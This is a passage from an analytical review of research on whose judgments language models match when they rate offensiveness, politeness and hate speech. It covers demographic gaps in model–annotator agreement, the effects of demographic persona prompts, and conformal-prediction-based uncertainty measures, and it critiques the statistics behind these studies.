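Even this result depended on how Alipour and colleagues combined each group's labels. When they used the most common label instead of the average, Gemini's interval for the NLPositionality data ran from 0.03 in favor of Black annotators to 0.27 in favor of White ones. For the Annotators with Attitudes data, both models' intervals reached zero. Gemini's correlation there was 0.85 for Black annotators and 0.84 for White ones.

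### Groups with fewer raters have lower correlations

In POPQUORN, switching from average ratings to majority labels lowered GPT-4o mini's correlation with White annotators from 0.67 to 0.56 but barely changed its correlation with Black annotators, which went from 0.42 to 0.43. The number of raters probably explains this difference. A typical comment has six or seven White raters, so averaging reduces the noise in their ratings, but with a single Black rater, the average and the most common label are the same. Much of the model's higher correlation with White annotators may therefore come from the greater precision of their averages.

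The other datasets fit this explanation fairly well. The gap is widest, at 0.25, in POPQUORN and the NLPositionality data, which have six or more White raters per text. It is between 0.05 and 0.14 in the other three, which have roughly two to four.

POPQUORN allows a more direct check. A correlation can be written as

correlation = slope × (spread of the model's ratings / spread of the group's ratings)

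where the slope is the number of points by which the group's average rises when the model's rating rises by one point. If a group's averages are noisy, their spread is larger and the correlation is lower, even if the slope is the same. Sun and colleagues report the spread of each group's averages, as a standard deviation. Multiplying it by Alipour and colleagues' correlations gives a number proportional to the slope:

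| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of the group's averages | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

So when GPT-4o mini rates one comment higher than another, the average ratings from Black, White and Asian annotators rise by almost the same amount. This calculation is rough, because the two studies filtered the dataset slightly differently and not every comment had raters from all three groups. But it suggests that the large gap in correlation is weak evidence about whether the model ranks comments more like White annotators or more like Black annotators.

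Alipour and colleagues also ran a permutation test, comparing each group's correlation with the correlations they got after shuffling the labels. The test shows that the models match each group better than chance, but not how much of the gap between groups comes from the number of raters. Shuffling annotators between groups while keeping each group's size the same would show that.

Noise in the averages can also inflate the gaps that Sun and colleagues measured, since a rating is usually further from a noisy average than from a precise one. They found that GPT-4 was about equally far from the two small groups, with a gap of 0.219 points for Asian annotators and 0.222 for Black annotators. Schäfer and colleagues avoided averages by comparing the model with individual annotators. With this method, GPT-4o's gap for Asian annotators was only 0.09 points and not significant, while its gap for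 Black annotators was still 0.22.

This is good evidence that the number of raters doesn't explain the whole gap between White and Black annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues also found a gap with equal numbers of raters per group, averaging 0.047 in similarity among instruction-tuned models. The gap is probably real but much smaller than the difference between 0.67 and 0.42.

Its cause is less clear. Black annotators in POPQUORN gave higher offensiveness ratings, so GPT-4o and Claude may have rated comments too low to match them. Or Black annotators' ratings may have varied more from person to person, which would put them further from any single answer. Schäfer and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they used absolute distances, which don't show whether the models' ratings were too high or too low for each group. Reporting the direction would help.

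### What predicts a match with an individual

To explain why the datasets disagree, Alipour and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict whether a model's label would exactly match an individual annotator's. A logistic regression adds up the effects of several predictors on the log-odds of an outcome:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a match, the x's are the predictors and the b's are their coefficients. The first version used only the dataset and the annotator's gender and ethnicity. The second added five predictors:

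- difficulty, the entropy of all the labels that annotators gave the text (minus a constant)
- sensitivity, the annotator's rank among the text's raters, from least to most offended
- agreement by ethnicity, which is higher when the annotator's label is closer to the average for their ethnic group on that text
- agreement by gender, calculated in the same way
- the offensiveness label

For GPT-4o mini, the pseudo-R² rose from 0.015 to 0.213. Pseudo-R² compares a regression's fit with that of one without predictors. It is 0 if the predictors don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. The 0.015 includes differences between datasets, so gender and ethnicity alone contributed less than that.

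The coefficients are easier to read as probabilities, so the last column below shows how each one would change a 60 percent chance of a match under the full regression. For the added predictors, it shows the effect of an increase of two standard deviations.

| Predictor | Coefficient without added predictors | Coefficient with added predictors | 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (compared with man) | −0.021 | −0.036 | 59% |
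| Black (compared with White) | −0.071 | −0.118 | 57% |
| Asian (compared with White) | −0.175 | −0.127 | 57% |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | 0.049 | −0.045 | 59% |
| Difficulty | | −1.747 | 21% |
| Sensitivity | | 0.499 | 71% |
| Agreement by ethnicity | | 0.251 | 66% |
| Agreement by gender | | 0.208 | 65% |
| Offensiveness label | | 1.788 | 90% |

How much people disagreed about a comment therefore predicts a match far better than who the annotator was. The demographic effects also differ from those the correlations suggested. In the regression without the added predictors, GPT-4o mini was less likely to match Asian annotators than Black annotators, and it matched women slightly less often than men, although its correlation with women was higher in four of the five datasets. One reason for the difference is that the two largest datasets supply about 91 percent of the annotations,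 so the regression mostly reflects those two.

### Are these factors really confounders?

Alipour and colleagues call the added factors confounders and conclude that these factors at least partly explain the models' demographic bias. A confounder differs between groups for reasons unrelated to the question and also affects the outcome. For example, if Black annotators happened to receive comments that were harder to label, a model would match their labels less often even if their judgments were like everyone else's.

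The rise in pseudo-R² shows only that the added factors predict matches, which they could do even if they were the same in every group. A better test of whether they explain the gaps between groups is whether the gaps shrink when they are added. For Asian annotators, the gap shrank with all three models. For Black annotators, it grew from 0.071 to 0.118 with GPT-4o mini and from 0.073 to 0.177 with Solar. With Gemini, it shrank from 0.035 to 0.025 and was no longer significant. The added factors may therefore account for part of the gap for Asian annotators, but they don't explain the gap for Black annotators with GPT-4o mini or Solar.

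Part of the relationship between difficulty and matching is arithmetic. If five annotators give a comment five different ratings, any model will match exactly one of them, whereas it can match all five if they agree. So even a good model will nearly always have a low match rate on a comment with divided labels, whoever rated it.

The growth of the Black gap may be an artifact of how Alipour and colleagues measured agreement. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a post has about 2.5 raters on average, and only 4 percent of the annotators are Black. A Black annotator is therefore usually the only Black annotator on a post, so the group average is that person's own label. The formula then gives the highest possible agreement score, even though there is nobody in the group to agree with. Because the regression associates high agreement with more matches, it overpredicts how often the model matches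 these annotators and attributes the shortfall to ethnicity.

The results for the three models are consistent with this. The coefficient for agreement by ethnicity was largest for Solar (0.351), smaller for GPT-4o mini (0.251) and very small for Gemini (0.058). The Black gap also grew most for Solar, less for GPT-4o mini and not at all for Gemini. Three models are too few to prove this, but researchers could test it by leaving out each annotator's own label and using only texts with at least two raters from the same group.

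A more fundamental objection is that sensitivity and agreement may be consequences of belonging to a group. Suppose a model matches strict annotators 70 percent of the time and lenient ones 50 percent of the time. If 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another are strict, the model will match the first group 66 percent of the time and the second 58 percent. Controlling for strictness removes this 8-point gap.

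Whether to adjust for strictness depends on why the first group is stricter. If the researchers happened to recruit unusually strict people, the gap is an accident of the sample, and removing it makes sense. But if people in the group are stricter because they have more often been targets of abuse, their strictness is part of the group's view, and adjusting for it removes what the researchers wanted to measure. The adjusted result then shows only whether a model matches equally strict members of both groups equally often. Someone choosing a moderation model would usually care about the unadjusted gap.

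The offensiveness label raises the same problem. Alipour and colleagues describe it as the document's label in the text but as the annotator's in the caption of their regression table. Controlling for a document's overall label is a sensible way to allow for groups that rated different material, but using the annotator's own label would remove much of the difference between groups, since a group that finds comments more offensive will label them that way.

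The findings about women, Asian Americans and Hispanic people remain contradictory. Alipour and colleagues are right that a ranking from a single dataset shouldn't be treated as a general fact about a model. But the regression doesn't show how much of the gap between White and Black annotators comes from how the datasets were made.

### Other models and languages

The published version also reports results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets. In both, all three models had higher correlations with White annotators than with Black annotators. In POPQUORN, Claude's correlations were 0.64 with White annotators and 0.40 with Black annotators, almost the same as GPT-4o mini's. The three models probably don't count as independent evidence, though, because they are all compared with the same averages for Black annotators, which are based on few ratings.

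All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. A more recent study by Occhipinti and colleagues, from September 2026, covers 23 open-weight models. The gap between White and Black annotators was about half as large in instruction-tuned models as in base models (0.047 compared with 0.089), and the gender gaps were below 0.01.

All five of Alipour and colleagues' datasets are in English. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) used 6,920 tweets from a sexism-detection challenge, slightly more than half of them in Spanish. Six people labeled each tweet, and the 725 annotators came from 45 countries. After removing rare groups, Mohammadi and colleagues found that demographics explain about 8 percent of the variance in sexism labels, the figure mentioned earlier, and that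 the tweet's content mattered most. They gave rarer groups more weight, so the share could be different for the actual mix of annotators.

Mohammadi and colleagues also had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models label tweets, and found that giving a model a demographic persona often did not bring its labels closer to people's. Researchers could use their data to measure default alignment in Spanish, but six raters per tweet are too few for a reliable average for most ethnic groups. It would be better to compare the models with individual annotators, as Schäfer and colleagues did.

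## Experiments that tell the model which group to judge as

When researchers use demographic prompting to make a model judge as a Black annotator, the model's ratings should move toward those of the Black annotators in the data, and by the right amount. Suppose Black annotators rate comments 0.2 points higher than the overall average, and the model's default ratings match that average. A faithful model would raise its ratings by 0.2 points. If a group rates texts the same way as everyone else, naming that group in the prompt should not change the model's ratings.

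### The models and the ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven are base models and twelve are instruction-tuned. All but one of the tuned models have a base version in the study, so comparing the pairs shows what instruction tuning changes.

The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, both from Pei and Jurgens's data, and the intimacy of Twitter posts. Occhipinti and colleagues report 43,402 human judgments of 7,210 texts, although their counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740. They excluded groups with very few annotators, such as Hispanic and nonbinary people, which left 16 groups: two genders, eight age ranges, three races and three levels of education.

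Each model rated the texts without a profile and then with profiles of one or two attributes, such as "you are 35 to 39 years old". The effect of a profile is a difference between two EMD similarities:

effect = similarity with the profile − similarity without it

Both similarities compare the model with the group named in the profile. A positive effect means the prompt brought the model closer to that group.

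### Default alignment with all the ratings and with one per group

Without a profile, the models were closest on average to White and college-educated annotators. The gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, equivalent to moving 36 and 19 percent of a model's probability by one point on the five-point scale. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

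Results differed between tasks, so the default group for education depends on which tasks these averages include. On politeness, all 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to college-educated people, but on offensiveness, nine of them were closest to people with a high school education or less. The gap between White and Black annotators also fell to 0.023 on offensiveness, and only nine of the 12 models were closer to White annotators.

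The gaps also reflect EMD similarity's penalty on groups with few raters. To remove it, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and recalculated the gaps, averaging over 20 random draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' gaps shrank too, but they all remained closer to White annotators across the combined tasks. The education gap reversed in two of them. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore trust the order of the groups for instruction-tuned models, but not the size of the gaps.

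This control still favors groups whose members agree. With one rating per group, a model scores 1 if it matches a unanimous group but less if it perfectly reproduces a divided group's answers, as in the earlier example of a group split between 2 and 3. Greater disagreement among Black annotators could therefore produce a gap even if the model matched both groups' distributions equally well.

Mode accuracy compares only the most common answers. Under this measure, the instruction-tuned models' race gaps were mostly larger, but some of the larger gaps may come from the greater number of White raters. The calculation went back to using all the ratings, and a group's most common answer is easier to identify with more raters. For example, if 60 percent of a group would choose the model's answer and 40 percent would choose one other answer, the model matches the recorded majority 60 percent of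 the time with one rater and 71 percent of the time with seven.

### What happened when the prompt named a group

Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, with an average gain of 0.014. For the instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others.

Similarity fell most on offensiveness. When the prompt told instruction-tuned models to judge as Black annotators, their similarity to Black annotators fell by 0.074. The corresponding drops were 0.035 for Asian annotators and for women, and 0.087 for Black women. On intimacy, similarity to Black annotators fell by 0.018, and on politeness, naming a minority group did not reduce similarity.

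To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's average rating was from the overall human average with how far the prompt moved the model's average. This table gives their results for instruction-tuned models, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, so that one point on the original scale is 0.25:

| Group named | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from prompt | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from prompt |
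|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average, but naming Black people in the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times that difference. Women's ratings were very close to average, yet naming women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts activate a stereotype of minority groups as more easily offended. They also write that the prompts raised offensiveness ratings for every group, but their figures show small decreases for White people and men.

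Exaggeration alone can't explain why the match with Black annotators got worse. If the models' default average had equaled the overall human average, it would have started 0.052 below Black annotators' average and ended 0.028 above it, which is closer. The worse match suggests that the models already rated many comments as more offensive than Black annotators did. In that case, even an increase of exactly 0.052 would have made the match worse.

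One model also accounts for much of the average loss on offensiveness. Across all profiles, the 12 instruction-tuned models lost an average of 0.011, but Ministral 14B lost 0.080. Without it, the average would be about 0.005. The loss for Black annotators is better established. Combined across the three tasks, it was 0.033, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.048 when the researchers resampled both models and annotators.

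### How a general shift can look like group alignment

A little algebra shows why a prompt can change a model's similarity to a group without making its ratings any more like that group's in particular. Let b be the model's default average minus the overall human average, d the group's average minus the overall human average, and Δ the shift that the prompt causes. The distance between the model's average and the group's changes as follows:

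before: |b − d|

after: |b + Δ − d|

If the model's ratings start well above the group's and stay above them, the distance changes by exactly Δ. An increase makes the match worse and a decrease makes it better, whichever group the prompt names. If the model's ratings start well below the group's, the effects are reversed. Either way, the group's real difference, d, does not affect the change.

The results fit this explanation closely. On offensiveness, the more a prompt raised a model's ratings, the more similarity fell (r = −0.93 across models and profiles). On politeness, the models' ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, and raising them tended to improve the match (r = 0.75).

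The similarity score can improve even when a prompt moves a model's ratings in the wrong direction, as the profile for Asian annotators shows. These annotators rated emails 0.027 less polite than average, so their own average was about 0.55. If a model starts at 0.38 and the prompt raises its average by 0.029, as it did for instruction-tuned models, the distance to the annotators' average falls from 0.17 to 0.14 and the similarity score improves. If the model instead lowers its ratings by the correct 0.027, the distance grows to 0.20 and the score gets worse.

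Some of the low politeness ratings could come from the order of the answers. Occhipinti and colleagues always listed the options from lowest to highest, so a bias toward the letter A would lower the ratings. They argue that position had little effect because the models' answers broadly followed people's (r = 0.83), but a smaller bias is still possible. Randomizing the order would rule that out.

A general shift may also explain some of the base models' gains. By default, these models overrated how offensive comments were, and most profiles lowered their ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues point out that the gain across all tasks grew from 0.014 to 0.032 when measured by mode accuracy, so it didn't come just from the models' spread-out probabilities. But Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that 58 percent of the human offensiveness labels are "not offensive at all". A model that chose this answer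 more often would match the most common answer of nearly every group more often, without distinguishing between the groups.

Comparing prompts with each other is more informative, because it removes whatever shift they have in common. Subtracting the shift for White annotators from the shift for Black annotators, and doing the same for their real averages, gives:

| Black minus White | Annotators | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
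|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.019 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |

Both kinds of model moved in the right direction on offensiveness and intimacy, sometimes by nearly the right amount, but in the wrong direction on politeness. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models produced a gender difference of 0.043, where annotators had almost none (−0.003).

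So the models' responses do contain some information about how racial groups differ, which their similarity scores obscure. But these differences are averages over many texts, so a model could get the average difference right and still raise its ratings for the wrong comments.

Occhipinti and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a different prompt, a short interview in which the model states the profile in the first person. For instruction-tuned models, this lowered the average effect by another 0.020 and made it negative for all 16 groups. The loss for Black annotators therefore appeared with both prompts, while the gains for White people and men appeared only with the original one. The change had little effect on base models, which still showed gains for every group.

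### Adding more attributes

*Demographic Prompting at Scale*, by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, tests whether models agree more with individual annotators when the prompt gives a fuller profile than race or gender alone. They tried every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, from 31 combinations for five attributes to 511 for nine. They used five open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, worded each prompt three ways and randomized the order of the answers. They measured agreement by accuracy for emotion labels and by weighted kappa for the other four tasks.

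The benefits varied greatly between tasks and models, as these kappas show:

| Task and model | No profile | Best profile | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |
| Toxicity, Qwen | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
| Offensiveness, Qwen | 0.205 | 0.256 (race) | 0.205 |
| Offensiveness, Gemma | 0.248 | none better than no profile | 0.175 |
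| Politeness, Gemma | 0.372 | 0.411 (occupation) | 0.393 |
| Politeness, Mistral | 0.448 | none better than no profile | 0.365 |

Profiles helped most on toxicity, where four of the five models improved with at least one combination. On politeness, only Gemma improved. How strongly an attribute predicted people's labels didn't reliably show whether naming it would help a model. However, each task had only five to nine attributes, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

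Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that one to three attributes work best and that the full set never helps. The full set was never the best choice, but it beat having no profile in several cases, including Qwen on toxicity and Gemma on politeness. The comparison is also uneven, because eight attributes give 92 profiles of one to three attributes but only one full profile. The highest of 92 scores is probably partly due to luck, so researchers should choose the best profile on one set of texts and test it on another.

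Some of the gains look like general shifts in the model's ratings. When the prompt gave Qwen the annotator's LGBTQ status, its exact matches on toxicity rose from 21 to 39 percent, but its match rate averaged equally over the five labels rose only from 24 to 26 percent. More than half of the human labels were "not at all toxic", so Qwen probably gained mainly by choosing that label more often. Naming the annotator's race had a similar effect on Qwen's offensiveness ratings. Exact matches rose from 29 to 38 percent, and the average over labels rose from 29 to 31 percent.

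The kappas also combine all annotators. Most of the offensiveness ratings came from White people, so a prompt could raise the overall score while lowering the model's agreement with Black annotators. To rule this out, researchers would have to report the scores for each group separately, as Occhipinti and colleagues did.

The two studies seem to disagree about politeness, although both used Pei and Jurgens's emails. Occhipinti and colleagues found small, mostly harmless effects, whereas Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that every profile with only one attribute lowered kappa for four of their five models. The studies used different models, prompts and measures. When the prompt named the annotator's gender, Llama 3.2's kappa fell from 0.349 to 0.282, but its exact matches rose from 26 to 31 percent. Whether the profile helped this model therefore depends on whether the measure gives credit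 for near misses.

### Earlier warnings and a newer explanation

Earlier studies had shown that a prompt can change many answers without making them more accurate. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave 17 models demographic profiles and tested them on seven datasets. In extreme cases, the profiles changed more than 80 percent of a model's predictions. Accuracy rose by as much as 8 percentage points, but models whose predictions changed more didn't improve more. Rewording the instruction while keeping its meaning could change up to 35 percent of predictions.

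Five of the seven datasets had no demographic information about their annotators, so Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from the annotators of another dataset. Accuracy still improved on some of the five. The borrowed profiles described people who had never rated those texts, so the improvement is unlikely to reflect knowledge of the actual annotators' views. A majority vote over answers to five different profiles may have helped by averaging out errors. Beck and colleagues warned against judging a model's demographic alignment only from its responses to prompts that include demographic profiles.

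Hu and Collier (2024) explained in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* why large gains were unlikely. The annotators' recorded attributes accounted for only 2.9 percent of the variance in Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings and 1.4 percent for politeness. By contrast, demographics, attitudes and behavior together accounted for 72 percent of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. On survey questions, prompted models predicted people's answers better when such attributes explained more of the variation. Offensiveness ratings differ little between groups, so poor results on this task don't show that models can never imitate groups.

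*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly separated general shifts from group-specific ones. Models estimated what share of people would find a text offensive, then predicted whether a particular annotator would be more or less likely than others to find it offensive. The estimated share shouldn't depend on the annotator, but adding a demographic profile made it more accurate. Without a profile, the models estimated a share below 10 percent for 37 percent of texts, while the real share was that low for 17 percent. With a profile and instructions to reason about its effect, the models' figure fell to 26 percent. Mentioning a particular person apparently made the models less likely to predict that nearly everyone agreed.

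Given only a profile, the models rarely made a useful group-specific adjustment and usually answered that the annotator would be no different. When Wang and colleagues also asked the models to reason about how the text might affect someone with that profile, the adjustments matched the groups' general tendencies better. The models still had difficulty predicting which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently. At best, they got the direction right less than 4 percentage points more often than chance.

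Wang and colleagues found clearer benefits from profiles when they averaged predictions over many annotators. They reasonably argue that averaging removes individual differences that hide a small demographic effect, but the benefit could also come from profiles making the model's answers more varied. Without a profile, the model gets the same prompt for every annotator of a text, so its yes-or-no answers vary little and their average tends to be close to 0 or 1. Varied answers can bring the average closer to that of a divided group, even if the model predicts "yes" for the wrong annotators. Shuffling the profiles among annotators would show how much of the benefit depends on matching each profile to the right person.

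Profiles can also change answers they shouldn't affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changing only a simulated person's attitude to risk changed models' choices of color for a phone case. Many such changes remained even when the prompt said the person had no color preference. So if a model's ratings change when a prompt names a group, that is weak evidence that the model has information about how that group rates texts.

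### What this says about default alignment

In these experiments, the prompts without a profile provide the best evidence about default alignment. With the tasks combined, the instruction-tuned models remained closer to White annotators under both of Occhipinti and colleagues' controls. The prompts with profiles add evidence about what the similarity scores measure, and that evidence makes the default result for offensiveness harder to interpret.

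The losses suggest that the instruction-tuned models' default ratings were already higher than Black annotators'. If so, the models' average ratings were closer to Black annotators' than to White annotators', which were lower. Yet the models were 0.023 closer to White annotators in similarity score, a gap that a difference in overall strictness can't explain. It might come from which comments each group found offensive, or only from how many raters each group had and how much they disagreed. Reporting the model's average rating alongside its similarity to each group would show such conflicts.

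The results don't support assuming that a model already answers as the group whose profile changes its answers least. On politeness, naming Black annotators changed the instruction-tuned models' average rating least, by 0.003, while naming White annotators changed it most, by 0.051. But all 12 of these models were closer to White annotators than to Black annotators by default.

Researchers also can't tell from a failed imitation whose judgments a model matches by default. A model might match Black annotators well without a profile and then exaggerate when the prompt names them. It might also match them poorly by default and improve only because the prompt corrects how strict it is in general. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare each prompted answer with every group's ratings, not just those of the group named in the prompt. If telling a model to judge as a Black annotator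 brings its ratings equally close to those of White, Black and Asian annotators, the prompt has improved its judgments in general without giving it a Black annotator's perspective.

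## Describing annotators by the model's uncertainty about their labels

A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.51 chooses the same label as one that gives it 0.99, so counting matching labels treats the two alike. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) instead calculate how well each annotator's labels fit a model's probabilities, then compare the results between demographic groups. They conclude that content-moderation models have biases against non-white people that accuracy scores don't reveal.

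The method borrows from conformal prediction, a technique for turning a model's unreliable probabilities into predictions with a known error rate. It may keep some of that reliability, depending on which parts of the technique it uses.

### How conformal prediction works

A label to which a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 may be wrong much more than 10 percent of the time. Conformal prediction allows for this by returning a set of plausible labels, which contains the correct one at a rate that the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

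1. Choose a non-conformity score, a number that is higher when a label fits the model's probabilities worse. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the label.
2. Collect a calibration set of n labeled examples that the model did not see in training, and calculate the score of each example's correct label.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
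4. For a new example, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration comments, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new comment contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model assigns "hateful" a probability of 0.95, the set contains only "hateful", but if it assigns 0.6, the set contains both "hateful" and "not hateful".

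This works because the correct label of the new comment also has a score, which is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. The general result is the coverage guarantee:

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the user accepts.

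The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that this is weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. But exchangeability fails if, for example, the calibration comments come from one platform and the new ones from another.

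The guarantee holds for any score, even random noise, although noise would produce sets too large to be useful. So the guarantee is not evidence that a particular score measures anything interesting. The guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90 percent group A and 10 percent group B. If the sets always contain the correct label for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90 percent. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this.

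Disagreement among annotators is another difficulty, because the guarantee covers only the kind of label in the calibration set. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions about which doctors often disagreed. They calibrated the sets on a single combined label per case, aiming for 72 percent coverage, but coverage of the doctors' own annotations fell about 10 percentage points short. To solve this, they calibrated on labels drawn at random from the spread of expert opinion on each case. This method still depends on how people annotate. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) applied it to galaxies and reports that the annotators' tendency to choose one class whenever they were unsure may have made the sets too small.

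### From the Brier score to the conformity delta

Urbinati and colleagues use the Brier score as their non-conformity score. For a text with K possible labels, the score of label y is

b(y) = (1/K) × Σ (oⱼ − pⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the model's probability for label j, and oⱼ is 1 for label y and 0 for the others. With two labels, this is just (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the label in question. A lower score means a better fit.

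They then calculate a conformity delta for each annotation:

delta = Brier score of the annotator's label − Brier score of the majority's label

The subtraction has a sensible purpose. Some texts are hard for a model whoever labels them, and an annotator who happened to receive many of these would otherwise seem to fit the model badly. Expanding the squares shows what is left:

delta = (2/K) × (probability of the majority's label − probability of the annotator's label)

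When there are only two labels, an annotator who dissents from the majority gets a delta of 1 − 2p, where p is the model's probability for the dissenter's label:

| | Score of annotator's label | Score of majority's label | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter, p = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | +0.6 |
| Dissenter, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dissenter, p = 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.6 |
| Annotator who agrees with the majority | same | same | 0 |

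The model therefore favors the majority's label when delta is positive and the dissenting annotator's label when it is negative. Urbinati and colleagues instead write that both ends of the scale show strong disagreement between the model and the annotator, and that 0 shows perfect agreement. But at −0.6, the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.8.

A delta of 0 doesn't show agreement with the model either. Suppose every annotator calls a comment hateful and the model gives that label a probability of 0.05. Every delta is 0, even though the model favors the other label. A model that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5 also has a delta of 0 for everyone, so the most uncertain model possible would appear to have no uncertainty.

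The delta also depends on which annotators supply the majority label. The paper introduces that label as the gold-standard label for the text, but the formal definition uses the majority within a subset of annotators, such as one demographic group. Under that definition, if only one non-white woman labels a post, her label is her group's majority, so her delta is 0 whatever label she chooses.

### Most of the deltas are zero

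Urbinati and colleagues applied the method to two corpora. The first, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), is one of the five datasets that Alipour and colleagues used and contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built the second, CREHate, for *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. It has 1,580 posts, 980 of them from SBIC, all newly labeled "hate" or "non-hate" by five people in each of five countries: Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Africa.

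According to Urbinati and colleagues, only 4.9 percent of the individual labels in SBIC and 9.7 percent of those in CREHate differ from the majority label. If so, about 95 percent of the SBIC deltas are 0 regardless of the model's probabilities.

Both percentages look too low. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) introduced SBIC in *Social Bias Frames*. They collected three annotations per post and report that pairs of annotators agreed about offensiveness 76 percent of the time. When three people choose between two labels and don't all agree, one of the three dissents and two of the three pairs disagree. The share of dissenting labels should therefore be half the share of disagreeing pairs, or about 12 percent.

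The difference may come from how Urbinati and colleagues converted SBIC's answers of "yes", "maybe" and "no" into labels. They may also have counted some labels more than once, because an annotator who names several stereotypes in one post creates several rows. They report 146,254 annotations, which is more than three per post and close to the 147,139 rows that Sap and colleagues list.

Lee and colleagues' results imply a lower limit on the share of dissenting labels in CREHate. The five countries' majority labels all matched on 56.2 percent of posts, split four to one on 25.5 percent, and split three to two on the remaining 18.3 percent. Each outvoted country must supply at least three dissenting labels out of a post's 25, so these splits alone make at least 7.5 percent of all labels dissents. A total of 9.7 percent would therefore leave very little room for disagreement within countries.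 But even if the true shares were twice as high as reported, most deltas in both corpora would still be 0.

### What the eleven models' scores showed

The study covers eight classifiers trained to detect hate speech or abuse, each with at least 1,000 downloads from Hugging Face in November 2024: IMSyPP, HateBERT, Dynabench, Twitter-RoBERTa-Base, Refugees, DistilRoBERTa, Pysentimiento and MuRIL. It also covers three general language models, Mistral, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about 7 billion parameters, which labeled the posts from a prompt without further training. Urbinati and colleagues divided the annotators into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

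Urbinati and colleagues first calculated F1 scores against individual annotators' labels. Refugees, a classifier developed by the UN Refugee Agency and Copenhagen Business School, had the highest score on SBIC (0.57) and tied with OLMo for the highest on CREHate (0.55). Of the 88 scores for particular groups, 80 were within 0.02 of the model's overall score. They report that women's labels were easier to predict in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and corpus. The three general models tended to do better on non-white annotators' labels in SBIC but on white annotators' labels in CREHate, so the F1 scores gave no consistent evidence of bias against non-white annotators.

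They also averaged each model's deltas over a whole corpus and interpreted a higher average as greater uncertainty. On SBIC, the averages ranged from −0.0071 to 0.0016. Only dissenters contribute to these averages, so dividing by their share of the labels, reported as 4.9 percent, gives the average delta for dissenters. This ranges from −0.14 for MuRIL to +0.03 for OLMo and BLOOM, which means that MuRIL gave dissenters' labels an average probability of 0.57, while OLMo and BLOOM gave them 0.48.

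When annotators disagreed, the models favored the majority's label about as much as the minority's. OLMo and BLOOM had the highest averages because they gave slightly more probability to the majority's label, not because they were less certain.

### Differences from the pool of annotators

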